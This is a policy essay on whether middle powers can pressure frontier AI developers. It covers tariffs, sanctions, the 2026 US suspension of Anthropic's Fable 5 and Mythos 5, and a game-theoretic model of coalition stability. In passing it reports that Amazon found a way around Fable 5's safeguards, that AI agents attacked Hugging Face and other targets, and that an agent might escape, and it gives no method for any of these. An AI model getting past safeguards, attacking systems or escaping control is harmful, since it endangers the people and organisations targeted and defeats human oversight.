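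The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety work is more voluntary than its safeguards inspections. A government can invite a team to visit a nuclear plant, read its procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to risk, but the team cannot close the plant. If safeguards inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month.

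An AI agency with the same rules would have the most power over countries without frontier developers and the least over the United States and China, which is the opposite of what middle powers want.

The leading nuclear powers were also closely involved in creating the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the United States drafted the statute with a small group of allies and uranium producers before bringing in the Soviet Union, India and others. A UN conference approved the statute in 1956. To take effect, it needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency could therefore legally have begun without either superpower, but many countries joined because they wanted nuclear technology and materials, which came largely from the United States and the Soviet Union. The two also led the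 drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which greatly expanded the agency's inspections.

The superpowers are much further apart on AI. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's support would be more convincing if it offered to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese developer's laboratory.

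The General Assembly could set up an agency by majority vote even if the United States objected, but middle powers do not vote as a bloc. On 25 November, one of its committees approved a resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). CNews reports 42 abstentions and says Russia proposed the resolution, with Belarus and North Korea among the co-sponsors. The EU and the United States objected to the draft. Russia's sponsorship may explain some of the opposition, so the vote is a poor guide to how a Norwegian or Finnish proposal would fare.

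Without the leading states, an agency could still publish standards and call meetings. It would learn that an unreleased model had crossed a capability threshold only if the developer or its government reported it. It could also inspect data centres in member countries, because legally only the host state has to consent. If Norway agreed, for example, inspectors could enter an American-owned data centre there and check whether the operator had declared the large training runs at that site, although the operator could avoid this check by moving the runs elsewhere.

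## Retaliation, dependence and the stability of a coalition

A developer that dislikes a foreign rule can move its training runs, leave the market or ask its own government for help. In 2025 and 2026 the US government repeatedly threatened or punished other countries over how they regulate American technology companies. None of these disputes was about safety tests for frontier models, but the same methods would work against a country that required such tests.

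### Tariff threats over digital rules

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. A day later Trump promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 and said he expected to impose high tariffs (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Earlier that week, American lawmakers had urged him to use Section 301 against the EU's digital laws (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

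Section 301 lets the US government respond to foreign policies that it considers unfair and that burden American commerce, including services and investment. It can respond with tariffs, which need not fall on the industry in dispute. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist whom 冯 interviewed, expects them to hit European exporters with no direct connection to technology. A Bavarian machine-tool maker could therefore lose its American customers because of a fine on an AI developer, and it would complain to Berlin and Brussels.

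Some trade threats work quickly. In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a 3% tax on large digital companies' Canadian revenue. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, a day before the first payments were due. France has charged a similar tax since 2019 and has kept it so far, even after Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine in June 2026. France is covered by the EU's common trade policy, which may explain part of the difference.

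The Supreme Court made such threats slower to carry out in February 2026, when it struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes how the administration is rebuilding them under Section 301, which requires an investigation. On 25 November, the administration proposed tariffs of up to 15% on goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea over excess manufacturing capacity. If it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, it could raise the rate to 20% for the EU and Japan and 25% for South Korea. These tariffs are unrelated to AI, but Washington could readily use the higher rates to punish a government that displeases it.

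### Trade deals, sanctions and withheld products

Trade deals can restrict regulators before any dispute begins. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, prohibits Canada from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, although a regulator may require it for a specific investigation. Canada could probably inspect a model it suspected of breaking the law, but it might have trouble demanding the code of every model before launch. Whether a model's trained weights count as source code is unsettled. Japan accepted a similar clause in 2019. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the two sides did not agree on which rules those were.

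The US government has also targeted individuals. In July 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered American platforms to block accounts and was overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted the sanctions that December, the same month it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. An official about to sign an order against an American developer now has to consider the risk of being personally sanctioned or barred from the US.

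Companies can retaliate without their government's help by withholding products. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its models that handle images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 excluded users based there. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. After Canada passed a law in 2023 that made platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. Blocking news cost Meta little because news mattered little to its business, but withholding a frontier model would cost its developer more.

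### How Washington switched off two models

A developer's home government can also withhold a model against the developer's wishes, as the US government did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day.

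*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon said it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order came in an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order covered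 foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The government's legal theory is weak on whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Under the rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, but a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Officials could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code is not an export under the rules, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The legal site Lawfare called the framework at least "facially plausible", but wrote before the letter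 was public. A customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never rule on the theory.

These doubts did little to protect foreign customers, because Anthropic obeyed at once. Washington also gained commitments from the halt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and releases for future ones, and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The Paris Call asks for similar commitments, but its six governments have no comparable way to get them.

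The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, several researchers call for European models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with the best American ones. He proposes securing access to those through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. A contract would help if a company chose to withhold its model, but it could hardly make Anthropic disobey an American order, so his plan relies mainly on the trade threats.

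A coalition should expect Washington to use this dependence. According to Brookings, it could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, apply pressure through military alliances, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings recommends that middle powers prepare by stockpiling chips, using several suppliers and building software that can move between clouds. These measures would let a government resist pressure for longer, though they would not replace a frontier model.

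### China as a supplier and a threat

Chinese open-weight models give middle powers a partial substitute for American AI. Brookings notes that these models are close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain. If OpenAI left a coalition's markets, many businesses could switch to them, which makes a threat to exclude OpenAI more believable. But anyone can remove the models' safeguards, and their developers may earn too little abroad to care about exclusion, so the coalition would be relying on suppliers it could control even less than OpenAI.

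In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also joined Pax Silica and the September call. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

China has previously punished a middle power that asked for an independent inquiry. In April 2020 Australia called for an international investigation into the origins of COVID-19. Within weeks China imposed an 80% tariff on Australian barley, and it later put duties of up to 218% on wine, which lasted until March 2024. Its official reason was unfair pricing. A government that demanded inspections of DeepSeek or Alibaba might well face similar retaliation.

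### Leicht's case against pressure from outside

Leicht concludes that middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier development. He thinks outside leverage was always weak because developers can enlist the US government and the UN has no power over an issue if a major power objects. He also sees no way an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, partly because the subject is polarised and defying foreign pressure wins votes. He expects a Democratic administration to be hardly more open to outside influence.

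He argues that the leverage that existed worked only while few people were paying attention, as with the GDPR. Governments now treat AI as vital to their economies and security, and the US government watches anyone who regulates its technology companies.

Leicht also thinks the attempt harms the safety cause in the United States, where campaigners have to answer accusations that they are importing European rules. Groups that openly planned to constrain America from abroad have made it harder to get even treaties that would have constrained it only incidentally. In middle powers, campaigners ask governments to use their limited influence in Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Some campaigners have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the race, which makes them look indifferent to their own country's interests.

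He would use that influence to build resilience at home. Criminals may find rich countries with unprepared governments attractive targets, and those governments can pay for defences even if they cannot change the models. Rearmament in Europe and East Asia has brought funding and political support for defensive technology. He also worries that AI could move income from local workers to American companies that middle powers would struggle to tax. He accepts that middle powers might one day influence AI development again, if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests.

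The tariff cases support Leicht on retaliation, but his claim about attention is too broad, because public anger helped Indonesia and Malaysia get concessions on Grok. Attention seems to hurt a rule that burdens companies before people can see the harm it addresses, and to help once they can. The damage to American safety politics is difficult to measure. The European example did not stop California from passing its law a year after the EU adopted the AI Act, but it may have made a federal law less likely.

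His two options, regulating developers and building resilience, are also less separate than they sound. Australia could not respond to the Medicare breach until it knew about it, so a rule requiring developers to notify victims is also a defensive measure.

### Three replies

Schwab and colleagues do not claim to refute Leicht, since they think the published record cannot yet settle the matter. They argue that states can close gaps in their own law before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit. Their data show how many gaps there are:

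- Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.
- Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than the technology.
- Prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities have to wait for harm.
- Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision at every stage from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five have more than one at each.

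A parliament does not need Washington's agreement to define its terms or give its testing body the power to act. Such reforms seem unlikely to provoke retaliation until an authority uses its new power against an American company, at which point Leicht's objection applies again.

Chatham House thinks durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than coordinating would. Until then, middle powers tend to put access to technology ahead of regulation. In its June 2026 comment on Mythos Preview, Chatham House already saw an opening because policymakers were alert, the threat was visible, companies were willing to cooperate, trusted technical bodies existed, and the public was alarmed. It advises middle powers to negotiate with companies as a bloc, using the companies' need for customers' trust and their interest in avoiding widespread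 disruption.

The summer of 2026 partly tested this idea. After agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets, governments produced the September call and the Paris Call, neither of which carries a penalty. A worse crisis might lead to binding rules, but it could also drive each government to turn for protection to whichever superpower had the best defensive models. Chatham House warns that choosing a side does not guarantee access in a crisis. The June halt supports the warning, since America's closest allies lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

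Advocates of a middle-power coalition accept part of Leicht's premise. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that middle powers needed a coalition to gain bargaining power. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* also quotes a participant who said some people working on frontier models in California wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". The remark was anonymous and second-hand, so it is weak evidence, but sympathetic employees could help as whistleblowers. The adviser's argument does not explain why members would stay in the coalition once Washington began to punish them.

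### When a member gains by leaving

In the invented four-market example, a developer earns 3, 2, 1.5 and 1 in markets A, B, C and D. Complying with the rule costs it 5, so it complies only if the markets that apply the rule are together worth more than 5. Suppose the developer changes its model everywhere when it complies. Every country then gains 2, whether or not it applies the rule, but each country that applies the rule loses 1 to retaliation.

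| Markets applying the rule | Does the developer comply? | Result for each member | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Yes | 1 | None outside |
| A, B and C | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| B, C and D | No | −1 | 0 |
| A, B and D | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | No; they are worth exactly 5 | −1 | 0 |

When all four are in the coalition, D gets 1 if it stays and 2 if it is the only one to leave, because the other three can maintain the standard without it. B and C have the same incentive to leave. A does not, because the standard collapses if it leaves and its payoff falls from 1 to 0. If B, C and D all leave, the standard also collapses.

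In a coalition of A, B and D, every member is pivotal. If retaliation reduces each member's payoff by *r*, a member gets 2 − *r* by staying and nothing by leaving, so it stays until *r* exceeds 2. A smaller coalition can therefore be more stable than a larger one. But it is difficult to form, because C gets the benefit without joining, and B and D would both rather be in C's place.

The retaliating state can also choose its target. Three units of retaliation spread evenly leave every member of the small coalition better off staying in. If all three units fall on D, it is left with −1 and leaves, and the standard collapses. A and B could prevent this by compensating D, since they each gain 2 and D needs just over 1 to stay. If the three members share their gains and losses, retaliation has to exceed 6 units in total to break up the coalition.

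The EU has part of such an arrangement in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which since December 2023 has allowed it to answer economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or restrictions on services. The instrument does not oblige the EU to defend Brazil or South Korea if they come under pressure for applying the same AI rule.

Members have less reason to leave a coalition when the developer can limit its safety measures to the markets that require them, for example by turning on filters only in those countries, because a country that left would lose those measures. Rules that protect only members' own users may therefore hold a coalition together better than rules that change the model for everyone, though they offer less protection against an agent that escapes.

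### The splits of 2026

The EU is the closest real equivalent of market A, but it does not act as one player. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica and was not on the September list that the Commission's president signed, and Germany was not among the first signatories of France's Paris Call. A threat against French wine puts pressure on Paris, whereas Berlin would feel more pressure from a threat against cars. Neither government can withdraw from the AI Act alone, but either can press the Commission to delay an order. Washington could therefore weaken A's enforcement without any member leaving the coalition.

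Neither the September nor the Paris signatories combined the EU's market with a commitment that could heavily burden a developer, so it is not yet known whether either group would hold together under retaliation.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the United Kingdom as "noticeably absent" from the September call. The UK's position resembles C's. British users would benefit if other countries made developers change their models, but signing could annoy the government that had just interrupted British access to new models. The public evidence also fits a less cynical explanation for the UK's absence, that it wanted to reserve its role as a broker for its G20 presidency in 2027.

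Staying out helps a country only if it spares that country from retaliation. Japan and South Korea signed neither declaration, yet both face the tariffs that Washington proposed in November. National Law Review reports no finding so far for only two of the economies under investigation, one of which is Norway, which helped launch the September call. These tariffs concern manufacturing, so they are not evidence of how Washington treats AI declarations. But a government that expects tariffs either way has less to fear from joining. In the example, if D loses 1 whether or not it applies the rule, it no longer gains by leaving.

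### US–China talks and the companies' own calls

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China said they would reopen the official talks on AI safety that had stopped in 2024. Axios reported in September that Washington had also announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. These arrangements could weaken a coalition of middle powers, because hesitant governments can say they are waiting for the two countries that matter most. The two could also agree on a narrow definition of an incident that other countries would find hard to widen. Middle powers could at least ask to receive the same warnings that the two countries send each other.

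The talks would strengthen the coalition if they led either country to regulate its own developers. Suppose American law already required tests that accounted for 3 of the 5 units of cost in the example. A foreign rule would then add only 2 units, so market A, which is worth 3, could enforce it alone. The US government would also have less reason to retaliate against a rule that largely matched its own.

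American policy has not gone that far. An executive order Trump signed around the start of June asks developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. According to Chatham House, some companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period, which is a reason to be cautious about their public support for rules.

At the June G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Such a coalition would include the government with the most power over American developers, but it would also let that government shape the rules and decide who gets the models. Days before the summit, the same government had cut off two models worldwide. OpenAI's Sam Altman objected that month to "the government picking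 the customers", although he supports extensive safety testing.

The companies' statements are more useful to middle powers when they concede a principle. When Anthropic protested against the June order, it said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to that standard, because its duties are published and companies have a right to reply before they are fined. Anthropic would find it awkward to ask Washington for protection against an order made under that law, though it might still do so if a major launch were at stake.
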